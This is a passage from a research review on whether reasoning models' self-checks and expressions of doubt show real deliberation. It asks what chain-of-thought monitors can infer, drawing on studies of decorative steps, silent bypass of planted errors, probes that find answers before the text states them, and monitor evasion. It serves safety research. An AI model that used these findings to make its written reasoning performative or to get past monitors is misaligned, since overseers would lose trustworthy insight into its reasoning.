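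Most of the eight models gave more candidate answers on the easy sets than on the hard ones. Magistral-Small, for example, gave 9.3 per trace on MATH-500 and about 4 on the AIME sets. A long run of rechecks after an answer therefore hints at an easy problem more often than a hard one, so the number of rechecks doesn't work as an alarm. A long trace, however, does hint at a hard problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compared easier and harder arithmetic problems in two GPT-OSS models, and the harder ones had longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons.

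Models can also learn to recheck their answers without learning to correct them, so frequent rechecking is poor evidence that a model does it well. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. Training on the six-answer traces gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the one-answer traces. Later reflections accounted for only 0.3 of those points. The other 3.75 came from better first answers, perhaps because the extra reflections showed the models more ways of solving each problem. The researchers also varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction from none to all, and the models became no better at correcting themselves.

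### Changes of strategy in mid-trace

Reflection can also change the approach before any answer has appeared. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such shifts in more than a million traces. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO and tested them at many points during training on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars to free one of them. GPT-4o judged whether the strategy had changed only in traces that contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually". Traces without a cue, or for which GPT-4o was unsure, counted as having no shift. GPT-4o agreed well with human annotators on mathematics (a kappa of 0.79), but in the work of Kou and colleagues a model judge reversed a trend despite a respectable kappa.

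Shifts appeared in about 6.3% of traces. That figure partly reflects the strict rule, and the models were small and had modest reasoning training, so it is weak evidence of how often shifts occur in a large reasoning model's traces.

In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44%. Most of this gap comes from pooling the three tasks. About 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, and the model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles whether or not it changed strategy. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. Adjusting for which problem the model was solving reduced this 18-point gap to about 8 points, so more than half of it was due to shifts being more common on hard problems. The remaining 8 points are more relevant to a monitor, because they mean that an attempt with a shift tends to do worse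 than other attempts at the same problem.

The crossword results conflict. In one analysis, traces with shifts were 10.5 points more accurate than those without, and in another, on the same number of traces, they were 6.2 points less accurate. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are not usable either. The paper's text gives R1's shift rate as 0.25% or less, but a summary table gives 4.96%. That table also implies that R1 was about 53% accurate on MATH-500, whereas Chen and colleagues recorded 96.3% on problems from the same collection. Something in the set-up probably kept R1 from working normally.

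Shifts did not help even when the model was uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words. In the most uncertain fifth of the mathematics traces, those with a shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without, a difference indistinguishable from zero after adjustment. In the other four fifths, the gap was 22.9 points. A change of strategy is therefore a stronger sign of a wrong answer when the rest of the trace looks confident.

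### Asking for a second look

Asking the model for a second attempt gave better results, mainly in mathematics. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let the model finish, then queried it again with the added words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 0.322 to 0.406 in mathematics and by less than half a percentage point on crosswords, and it barely changed on Rush Hour.

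The second attempt turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. The model had started with about 217,000 wrong answers and 103,000 right ones, so it flipped about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because there were about twice as many wrong answers to begin with. The gain is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones when made to look again. A model that started above 50% and flipped its answers at these rates would lose accuracy. The other cues in the study also asked for reconsideration, so some of the gain may come just from making a second attempt.

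Chen and colleagues tried a more elaborate prompt on 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer, then used instructions and worked examples to prompt the model to find the cause of its failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of the 62. The models evidently could solve many of these problems, but their own checks had not led them to the right answers. Because all 62 original answers were wrong, the experiment couldn't show how many right answers the same prompt would have changed to wrong ones, which is a serious gap given the result with the plainer cue.

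Both experiments change what the model reads, so they don't show what a spontaneous "wait" does, but they suggest that a reflection's content matters more than its presence. The link between reflection and correctness may also vary between generations of models. In MiniMax-M2, a newer model that Chen and colleagues tested, self-monitoring made up a larger share of correct traces than of wrong ones. In R1, its share was not larger in correct traces.

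### A "wait" before or after the answer becomes likely

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that a model gives to "wait" as the first word of a new paragraph. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, this averaged 25.75% in wrong traces and 15.40% in right ones. For QwQ-32B, the word that best distinguished the two was "alternatively", which averaged 17.75% in wrong traces and 7.81% in right ones. These averages do not adjust for difficulty, so hard problems could again cause both the hesitation and the error.

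Hwang and colleagues then separated the uses of "wait" by position. They forced the model to answer at successive points in each trace and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In traces that ended correctly, this probability usually jumped at some point instead of rising steadily. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A typical rethink is "Wait, but actually ...", where the model is still searching for the answer, and a typical recall is "Wait, but let me double-check ...", where it already has the answer.

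These names describe only where a phrase appears in the trace. "Wait, that's interesting" counts as a rethink if it comes before the leap, even though the model isn't reconsidering anything. The distinction is still useful, because a reader who treats every "wait" alike confuses hesitation during a search with routine checking at the end. But a monitor can't apply it directly, because finding the leap requires the finished trace, the model's token probabilities and the correct answer.

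What followed a "wait" also differed between models. Hwang and colleagues compared the distilled R1 model, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, which started from the same base but was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning traces. s1.1 wrote about one and a half times as many "waits" before the leap, but in the distilled R1 model such a "wait" was about four times as likely to be followed closely by a rise of more than 80 points in the probability of the correct answer. Training on 1,000 traces was apparently enough to teach s1.1 to write "wait", but not enough to make those "waits" lead to the correct answer as often.

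The link between "wait" and wrong answers isn't evidence that the word does harm. When the researchers suppressed the words associated with wrong answers in the distilled R1 model ("wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if"), its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. The same treatment lowered QwQ's accuracy from 74.7% to 70.1% but raised s1.1's by a percentage point. Because the researchers suppressed several words at once, including some very ordinary ones, the results can't be attributed to "wait" in particular. They do fit the idea that models use these words more when they are struggling with a problem, and that the words sometimes help them recover.

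### Revisions that come late and close together

Timing can also be informative without an answer key. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi studied 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored how strongly each line reconsidered or retracted something. Lines above a chosen score counted as backtracks. Successive backtracks that started no more than 500 words apart formed a burst.

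Whether a trace contained a backtrack did little to predict whether it was correct. At moderate thresholds, 93.0% to 95.8% of correct traces on AIME 2024 contained at least one, as did more than 99% of wrong traces, so the likelihood ratio is barely above 1. Wrong traces did not typically backtrack earlier, either. The first backtrack came after about 2,000 words in the median correct trace and about 3,000 in the median wrong trace.

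The contrast between correct and wrong traces was at the end. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4% to 5% of lines were backtracks if the answer was right and 21% to 25% if it was wrong. Wrong traces also averaged about 4.7 bursts of two or more backtracks, against 1.8 for correct ones. Correct traces typically contained a repair or two and then little further revision, while wrong ones often contained revisions right up to the end. Dividing each trace into twentieths partly addresses the objection that wrong traces are simply longer. It doesn't remove the effect of difficulty, and a model that never finds a satisfactory answer will almost inevitably be revising near the end.

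The pattern held for two other models and two other problem sets, but it was much weaker on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. There, Qwen3-8B averaged 1.05 bursts in wrong traces and 0.77 in correct ones.

A single strong backtrack is weak evidence that a trace is wrong. Of the lines that scored between 60 and 70 on AIME 2024, 55.2% came from wrong traces. The paper compares this with a baseline of 26.8%, which is the share of traces that were wrong. But wrong traces are about two and a half times as long as correct ones, so, judging by median lengths, close to half of all lines would come from wrong traces regardless of score. Trace length therefore explains most of the gap between 55.2% and the paper's baseline.

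Length also worked well as a filter for finished traces. Dropping every trace over 10,000 words removed 38.6% of the traces and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 73.2% to 82.9% among the rest. A filter based on bursts removed more traces, 47.4%, but reached only 77.8% accuracy. A plain count of backtracks did slightly better, at 79.2%.

Monitoring is harder when the monitor has to act while the model is still writing. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built a version of their filter that used only the text so far. After 2,000 words it flagged 21.7% of the AIME 2024 traces, and accuracy among the rest was 73.5%, practically the same as with no filter. By 12,000 words accuracy had risen to 79.4%, but a simple cut-off at that length reached 80.6%. The paper presents the early filter as a success because cutting off every trace at 2,000 words would be disastrous, which is true but doesn't show that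 the early flags are informative. The bursts seem more useful for describing failure than for predicting it.

### What counting cannot settle

Suppose two models write "let me check" after a correct sum and then confirm it. One recomputes the sum and would have noticed a mistake, while the other copies its earlier line and would have confirmed any answer. On correct work their traces can be identical, so counts can't distinguish them. Counting wrong answers that later became right helps a little, but only changing the trace can show whether the check caused the correction or the model was about to find the answer anyway.

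Problem difficulty also complicates these counts, and collecting more traces won't fix that. If revisions are just more common on hard problems, they can still serve as a warning, but the warning may fail on a different mix of problems. A warning threshold set on AIME problems, where one attempt in three or four goes wrong, would raise mostly false alarms on easy homework.

This kind of counting doesn't work for misbehaviour, because an agent that wonders whether it may delete some files has no first and final answers to compare. In arithmetic, a "confirmatory" reflection, which keeps the original answer after a doubt, is usually fine because that answer was usually right. But when an agent doubts whether it has permission and then keeps its original plan, that may be the behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch.

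## Interventions on the text: whether the model uses its own self-checks

Experimenters can test whether a model uses its self-checks by changing a number in the check, or in the work being checked, and seeing whether the answer changes too. Counting checks wouldn't reveal this, because two models can write the same correct check even if only one of them would have noticed a mistake. These experiments cover mathematics, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They test whether the model uses a doubt it expresses, but not whether the doubt is informative.

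### Changing one step and forcing an answer

The simplest experiment is to corrupt a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes, but this works badly for self-checks. If the earlier work already contains the right result, the model can take its answer from there, so corrupting the check changes nothing. The model might still have relied on the check if the earlier work had been wrong.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those spoiled as well. Their True-Thinking Score for a step *s* is

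TTS(s) = ½ ( |P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)| + |P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)| )

y* is the answer the model gave at the end of its full trace, and C is everything it wrote before the step. A prime marks a spoiled version, in which the researchers shifted the numbers by 1 to 3 in either direction, or deleted the step if it contained no number. P is the probability that the model gives y* when the researchers stop the trace right after the step and add the words "The final result is" to force an answer. The first difference is large for steps that the answer needs, and the second for steps that could rescue the answer if the earlier work were wrong, as a good check should. Because the differences are absolute values, a step counts as used whether it helps or harms.

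In the example of the three invoices that add up to 200 dollars, the model adds them correctly, writes "Wait, let me check that" and confirms the total. The table gives made-up probabilities that each of two models answers 200.

| Invented model | Everything intact | Check spoiled | Earlier steps spoiled | Both spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its check | 0.980 | 0.950 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Ignores its check | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.110 | 0.106 |

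The first model's score is ½ (0.030 + 0.700) = 0.365, and the second's is ½ (0.002 + 0.004) = 0.003. With the earlier steps intact, spoiling the check has little effect on either model. Only the second pair of probabilities shows that the first model would have relied on its check if the earlier steps had been spoiled.

Zhao and colleagues first posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it in 2026, adding newer and much larger models. They call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that spoiling the step changes the probability of the answer by half a percentage point or less on average. On MATH, the set of competition problems from which MATH-500 is drawn, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps and about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's were decorative by this definition. The threshold is arbitrary but not obviously too generous, because in a separate test on the activations of one of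 the smaller models, steps scoring below 0.03 behaved like steps scoring zero.

### Self-checks are about as decorative as other steps

The available figures don't support the suggestion in the paper's title that self-checks are especially suspect. In the first version, Zhao and colleagues reported that about 12% of self-checks in a distilled Qwen-2.5 model and 21% in a small Nemotron model scored below 0.005. *True-Thinking Score (TTS)*, a replication by the AI company Thinking Machines, found much higher shares of low-scoring self-checks on 50 MATH-500 problems per model, but ordinary steps scored just as low. The fourth column below is calculated from the replication's counts.

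| Model | Decorative share of all steps | Decorative share of self-checks | Self-checks as a share of decorative steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.3% | 56.5% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.1% | 54.7% | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 35.1% | 36.3% | 21% | 70% |

Self-checks make up almost the same share of decorative steps as of all steps (7%, 10% and 20%). In these models, then, a step that begins with "wait" is about as likely to affect the answer as other steps are.

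Two features of the replication probably inflate its percentages of decorative steps. Thinking Machines split the traces at words such as "so" and "wait", which can separate "Wait, let me re-check" from the recalculation that follows, so the short fragment counts as a decorative self-check. The replication also tracks the probability of the correct answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues track the probability of the model's own answer. When a model fails a problem, the correct answer may have a probability near zero throughout, and then no step can show an effect. The models failed 30% to 42% of the problems, perhaps because the default settings limited them to 4,096 tokens. Neither feature obviously explains why the percentages for self-checks and other steps are so close.

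Zhao and colleagues also tried to make models use self-checks they had ignored. They collected cases in which the earlier steps were spoiled, the self-check was correct, and the model still gave the wrong answer. From other traces, they computed the average difference in activations between steps with very high scores and steps with a score of zero. Adding this difference to the activations at the words of the ignored check restored the right answer in at most about 51% of cases, so the check often contained what the model needed. Part of this effect may come from disturbing the activations in any way. In a related test, which aimed to make models disregard a faulty step, adding a random vector restored the right answer in 21% to 77% of cases, depending on the model and problem set.

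### What small changes and forced answers can miss

The True-Thinking Score can underrate reflection markers. A sentence such as "Wait, let me check that" contains no result and can help only through what the model writes next. But the test stops the trace right after the sentence and prompts the model for an answer, so a marker that triggers an essential recalculation can score zero. To measure that effect, an experimenter has to delete the marker and sample many continuations from the model.

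Changing only the numbers can also leave the answer visible in the text. One of the paper's examples of a decorative check comes from a trace that simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x*. Spoiling the check changed the probability of that answer by less than one part in a billion, whether or not the earlier steps were spoiled. But the earlier steps end with "= cot *x*", which contains no number to change. The model could presumably still read the answer there, so the example shows little about whether it would have used the check if those steps had reached a wrong answer.

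Very easy questions raise a different problem. In another low-scoring passage, the model has found that 20% of 50% of 80 is 8, decides to verify this "another way", and multiplies 0.2 by 0.5. A capable model can answer this question without any working, so all four probabilities are probably close to 1 and no step can score high. Calling the step "decorative" is fair if that means only that the answer didn't depend on it. On very hard questions, the probability of the final answer stays near zero, whatever the latest step contains, until the working gets close to a solution. This may be one reason later steps tend to score higher.

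It may also explain a puzzling result from Zhao and colleagues. On AIME problems, which are hard for the distilled Qwen-2.5 model, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and they concluded that difficulty doesn't necessarily make models rely more on what they write. Experiments that let the model keep writing after its text is changed suggest that models do rely more on it when problems are harder.

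### Errors that disappear without comment

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted errors in reasoning traces and let the model continue. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model with no special training in reasoning that writes numbered steps when asked. They took questions it had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and deleted the steps after it. In GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, they changed a number or an operation. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they inserted false claims, such as a confident statement that a wrong option was right.

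Suppose a reasoning step about buying 3 more apples is edited to say 7. The model can continue in three ways. In error propagation, it adds 7 and gets the wrong total. In open correction, it writes something like "Wait, the problem says 3" and recovers. In silent bypass, it continues with the total for 3 apples without mentioning the 7. Across 21,238 continuations, a language model judge classified 45.3% as silent bypass, 26.9% as open correction and 27.8% as error propagation.

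The figure for open correction is almost certainly too high, because the judge's instructions counted a continuation as a correction if it used the right value, even if it never mentioned the error. Two human annotators, who required some sign that the model had seen the error, reclassified 86 of 119 sampled "corrections" as silent bypass. The researchers tried four versions of the judge's instructions, and the share of bypass among continuations with a right answer ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The version that gave 89.2% agreed best with the annotators. If that version is right, only about 8% of all continuations corrected the error openly, and about 64% bypassed it silently. The share of error propagation hardly depends on these judgements, because it rests mainly on whether the final answer was wrong.

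A monitor should therefore not conclude that an error has survived just because the trace shows no doubt. The last column below gives the share of wrong final answers among continuations with no open correction, according to the judge's original labels.

| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Silent bypass | Open correction | Error propagation | Wrong answer if no open correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
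| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 4% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 35% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% | 52% |

When the model doesn't mention a planted error, the error almost never leads to a wrong answer on easy word problems, but it does about half the time on BIG-Bench Hard. Under the annotators' stricter definition of a correction, the last two percentages would fall, though not below 22% and 41%.

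Models also differ in how visibly they correct errors. The final OLMo-3 RL-Zero checkpoint wrote "wait" after most of the arithmetic errors that Kou and colleagues planted, so the absence of a visible correction would be better evidence that a step is sound in its traces than in Gemma's.

### How difficulty changes the picture

The rise from 3.9% to 40.9% doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because the easy problems had altered numbers and the harder ones had false claims. When Jia and Mu tested the opposite pairings, false claims on GSM8K led to a wrong answer in only 6.5% of cases, while altered numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic did so in 64.5%. Errors from adding 1 to a number propagated about as often as errors from doubling it, which is some reassurance about the small shifts in the True-Thinking Score.

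Their headline statistic, that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%, is less convincing. The calculation treats multistep arithmetic as its own difficulty level, and all the errors at that level are numerical. False claims on the same arithmetic task propagated only 18.6% of the time, so the type of error clearly matters there. Scoring faults also inflate the figures for BIG-Bench Hard. In a small random sample of its continuations, the annotators found error propagation in 24%, while the automatic labels gave 44%.

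A comparison within MMLU avoids most of these problems, because its subjects share one format and one set of planted claims. Error propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma is strong, to 53.7% on questions about global facts. A weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, followed the planted errors more often than Gemma on all three collections. The text seems to matter most near the limit of what a model can do, which fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that models may have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks.

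This is compatible with many of the steps on AIME being decorative. A long trace on a hard problem may contain dead ends and restatements that don't affect the answer, along with a few steps whose results the model needs. An error in one of those few steps would spread, even though the average step scores close to zero.

Whether the same holds for reasoning models is less certain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed planted errors in only 16.8% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard and 2.7% on MMLU. But Jia and Mu planted these errors in the numbered steps that the model writes after its reasoning trace. The model may already have worked out the answer by then, so the result is at best indirect evidence about the trace itself.

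The text can still be accurate in cases of silent bypass. As Jia and Mu point out, their test shows whether the text affects the answer but leaves open whether it reflects the model's internal computation. A model could solve a sum internally and then write down exactly how it did so. Altering the written version wouldn't change the answer, but the original would still be an accurate record, which is enough for a monitor. However, silent bypass does mean that the text can't be treated as a complete record, because the model evidently did something about the error that it never wrote down.

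### Adding and removing "wait"

Other interventions add expressions of doubt to the trace or prevent them. The best-known early example, *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025), appended "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, and reported better results from the extra reasoning that followed. Wang and colleagues (2025) suppressed "wait", "hmm" and similar words as the model wrote, and reported much shorter traces with little loss of accuracy.

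The two results don't contradict each other. If most reflections are confirmatory, removing many of them barely affects accuracy, and making a model continue can still correct an occasional wrong answer. Neither result shows that the word itself has an effect, since appending anything that prevents the model from stopping also gives it more room to reason. Later work has made both results look less general. Suppressing "wait" along with four other words lowered accuracy in two of the three models that Hwang and colleagues tested, and Kou and colleagues' comparison of an inserted "Wait," with "Next," was inconclusive.

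A more controlled experiment uses a number instead of the word. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) had four chat models of 7 to 15 billion parameters solve GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. After every step, the models stated their percentage confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each trace, given the correct solution. In a validation test, it had identified the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions from another collection.

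The models' confidence gave almost no warning of their errors. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at only 8.7% of errors in Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% in each of the other three models. When a step before the first error in one trace was paired with a step at the same position in another trace, at or after its first error, confidence was lower at the second step in 50% to 56% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

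Theron then cut traces off at the first error, replaced the stated confidence with either 95% or 10%, and let the models continue. A third version kept the model's own confidence values and added a sentence beginning with "Wait" and identifying the step as wrong. The first three numeric columns show how often continuations from a wrong step reached the right answer, and the last two show the same for continuations from a correct step.

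| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Wrong step, "Wait" sentence | Correct step, 95% | Correct step, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Because the 95% and 10% tags differ only in their numbers, the gain must come from the stated confidence and not from the interruption. The models do act on doubt that someone else inserts into their text, but they also act on it when it is wrong, and abandon correct work. For Llama, a 10% tag raises accuracy by 10.2 points after a wrong step and lowers it by 13.0 after a correct one. A monitor that inserted such tags would therefore improve Llama's accuracy only if more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0) = 56% of its alarms were right. The same calculation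 gives thresholds of 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 (from only 25 problems) and 67% for Mistral.

The "Wait" sentence worked best, but it also gives the model the most help because it identifies the faulty step. Theron did not try it on correct steps, so how often it would spoil correct answers is unknown. The prompting experiment by Chen and colleagues has the same gap.

Another version of the experiment shows that a model can use a doubt that is uninformative. Theron told the models to re-examine their work whenever their confidence in the solution fell below 50%, and again inserted a 10% tag. Llama then wrote revision words such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92.3% of continuations from wrong steps and 91.7% of those from correct ones. Phi-4 did so in 83.5% of continuations in both cases. The likelihood ratio of these words is practically 1, so a reader would learn almost nothing from them about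 whether the step was wrong. Yet Llama recovered from 32.5% of the wrong steps with the 10% tag, compared with 16.6% with the 95% tag.

These were chat models without reinforcement learning for long reasoning, and giving a requested percentage after every step is different from writing "wait" unprompted. In the OLMo-3 RL-Zero model, "wait" did help to distinguish planted errors from clean text. Theron leaves open the possibility that the chat models may have registered their errors internally without the percentages reflecting it.

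### Scaffolding or information?

One interpretation of such results is that reasoning traces help models without meaning what they seem to mean. Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues defend this view in *Beyond Semantics* (2025) and related papers. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using the steps of a search algorithm as traces. The models often found a correct path after producing a trace with invalid steps. Models trained on traces from other mazes did about as well as those trained on the matching traces. If a trace can help without being correct or even relevant, then "wait, that's wrong" may also help without reflecting a change of mind, which would be only the reader's interpretation.

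The experiments support part of this view. Many steps have no measurable effect on the answer, and models recover from errors that they never mention. But the strongest version, in which content doesn't matter at all, doesn't fit Theron's result that 10% and 95% have different effects in the same place, or the spread of planted errors on harder questions. Also, the maze models' training data never used their symbols with any other meaning, whereas a language model's training data includes many texts in which someone writes "wait" or "that's wrong" while correcting a mistake. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that the words affect a language model in something like their ordinary sense.

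Emmons and colleagues (2025) make the main reply to the scaffolding view, an argument from necessity, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They distinguish text that rationalises an answer the model would have reached anyway from text that forms part of the computation. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the intermediate results must appear in the text in some form, where a monitor has a chance of reading them. Proponents of the scaffolding view can accept most of this and still object that the form need not be plain English. So far the models under study do mostly write in readable language, but they do so because of their training, and the argument does not guarantee it.

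The argument also gives more reason to rely on some parts of a trace than others. Suppose a model replaces 105 with 115 in the middle of a long calculation. If later steps depend on that number and the model can't hold it internally, it has to write 115 somewhere in the text, but it doesn't have to write "wait, that's wrong". On hard tasks, a monitor should therefore expect important corrections to appear as changed values or plans, with or without an expression of doubt, and would do better to compare the values than to search for such phrases.

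None of these experiments involved misbehaviour. Zhao and colleagues ask whether a model could write that it will follow a safety rule without that sentence affecting what it does, but they leave the question to future work. Shifting numbers would not test this. The test would have to remove or reverse the sentence about the rule, let the agent continue, and check whether its actions changed. If the agent followed the rule either way, the original sentence would be decorative in the technical sense, even though it correctly described what the agent did.

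## Measurements inside the model: whether doubt in the text matches doubt in the activations

Editing a trace can show whether a doubt the model has written affects what it does next, but not whether the model was still undecided when it wrote it. To test that, researchers try to predict the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for every token. If they can do so long before the trace states the answer, the deliberation in between may be performative. If "wait" appears mostly where the prediction is uncertain or changing, the word is more likely to reflect real doubt. The measurements so far come from multiple-choice questions, logic puzzles and mathematics, where there is a definite answer to predict.

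### Predicting the answer before the trace states it

Boppana and colleagues made the most direct comparison of text and activations, using the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Their questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions usually take several steps. At successive points in each trace, they used three methods to predict which of four options the model would finally choose, right or wrong. An activation probe used the activations up to that point. Forced answering made the model choose an option immediately. A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, inferred from the trace so far which option the model favored.

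The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token so far, averages the activations using those weights, and converts the result into a probability for each option. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the best such probe predicted 88.0% of final answers, averaged over all points in the traces. A simpler probe that saw one token at a time predicted 31.9%, not much above the 25% expected from guessing. A tool that checks the activations only at the word "wait" would therefore miss most of the available information about the answer.

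The researchers define performativity as the gap in accuracy between the text monitor and the probe (or forced answering) at the same point in the trace. If the probe predicts 80% of final answers a tenth of the way through and the monitor 30%, the gap is 50 points. To summarise whole traces, they compare how fast each method's accuracy rises, which they call its slope. For R1, the slopes of probe and monitor differ by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and by 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU-Redux, which tests recall, the probe did well from the start and the monitor caught up from far behind, while on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions both started low and improved at nearly the same rate. A slope difference near zero would also result if the monitor trailed by a constant amount, but the initial gap on GPQA-Diamond was much smaller too.

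One MMLU-Redux question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed.

The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions. The researchers told Gemini not to solve the question itself, to treat discussion of an option as neutral, and to make no prediction until the text favored one answer. Under these rules, a monitor can predict almost nothing at the start of a trace. Someone who knew the subject could guess the answer to an easy question, and so probably the model's answer, without reading the trace. The gap therefore measures how long the model takes to reveal its answer in words, as the researchers intended, but it understates how well a knowledgeable overseer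 could predict that answer.

The probe was also weaker on GPQA-Diamond, where its average accuracy for R1 was 67.8%. The researchers had trained it on MMLU-Redux and applied it unchanged. A weaker probe produces a smaller gap, but forced answering, which needs no training, also started low on GPQA-Diamond and improved gradually. The contrast between easy and hard questions is therefore probably real, and it fits the distinction Korbak and colleagues draw between easy and hard tasks.

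### The evidence for "almost exclusively"

Boppana and colleagues' data show that backtracking and "aha" moments are more common in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the difference is more modest than their abstract suggests when it says these moments occur "almost exclusively" in such responses. Displayed doubt is therefore a less reliable sign that the model had not yet settled on an answer than the abstract implies.

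Gemini labelled every step that backtracked, expressed a sudden realisation or reconsidered earlier reasoning. The researchers call these steps inflection points. They then separated out the high-confidence traces, in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. The ratio in the last column is calculated from their rates.

| Model on MMLU-Redux | High-confidence traces | Inflections per step in these | Inflections per step in the others | Ratio |
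|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 2.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 124 of 514 | 0.053 | 0.096 | 1.8 |

Inflections were about twice as common when the probe was less confident, which is far from "almost exclusively". If R1's traces were equally long in both groups, about 24% of its inflections would come from high-confidence traces. Those traces are probably shorter, but they would have to be about a sixth as long as the others to reduce that share to 5%.

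The comparison doesn't isolate shifts in belief, either. The second group includes every trace in which the probe's confidence was ever below 90%, so it may include traces where confidence stayed near 85% throughout or rose slowly. The table therefore links inflections to lower confidence, but showing a link to large shifts would need a different comparison.

A single inflection is also weak evidence for a monitor. Suppose every trace had 50 steps and inflections occurred independently at R1's rates. At least one would then appear in 64% of high-confidence traces and 90% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Seeing an inflection would raise the probability that a trace is not high-confidence from 59% (307 of 522) to 67%. Seeing none would be stronger evidence, lowering that probability to 28%. R1's rates don't apply to every model, since GPT-OSS has more inflections per step in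 its high-confidence traces than R1 has in its less confident ones.

Question difficulty is again a possible explanation, because R1 would show both high confidence and little reflection on a question it can answer from memory. The labelling may also bias the results towards the claim, because Gemini was told to flag only genuine changes of course and may have skipped many routine checks, which are the most likely to be performative. And because the probe predicts the model's own answer, even a perfect match between doubt in the text and low confidence would show only that the model had not settled on an answer, not that its answer was wrong.

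The abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) keeps the phrase "almost exclusively", and the lay summary describes inflections as "strongly associated" with large shifts. Boppana and colleagues word the finding most accurately in a summary on the website of Goodfire, an interpretability company. They write that highly confident responses contain half as many inflections, and that individual inflections do not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

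### Does the text change when the prediction changes?

The second statement comes from a test of timing within traces. If "wait" reflects a change of mind, it should appear close to a jump in the probe's prediction. The researchers counted a jump when the probability of the leading option changed by 20% between two steps, and looked for inflections within the next ten steps. They also looked for jumps after inflections.

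For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a jump as elsewhere. This would fit a model whose internal prediction changes before its text does. But the pattern did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and jumps were not much more common after an inflection on either set. The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret because the paper's main text and appendix describe them differently. According to the main text, inflections tend to precede jumps on both sets. According to the appendix, jumps predict inflections on MMLU-Redux, while on GPQA-Diamond inflections are more likely where there has been no jump. The trends also changed substantially with the window length and the jump-size threshold. The researchers reasonably conclude that there is no simple local relationship.

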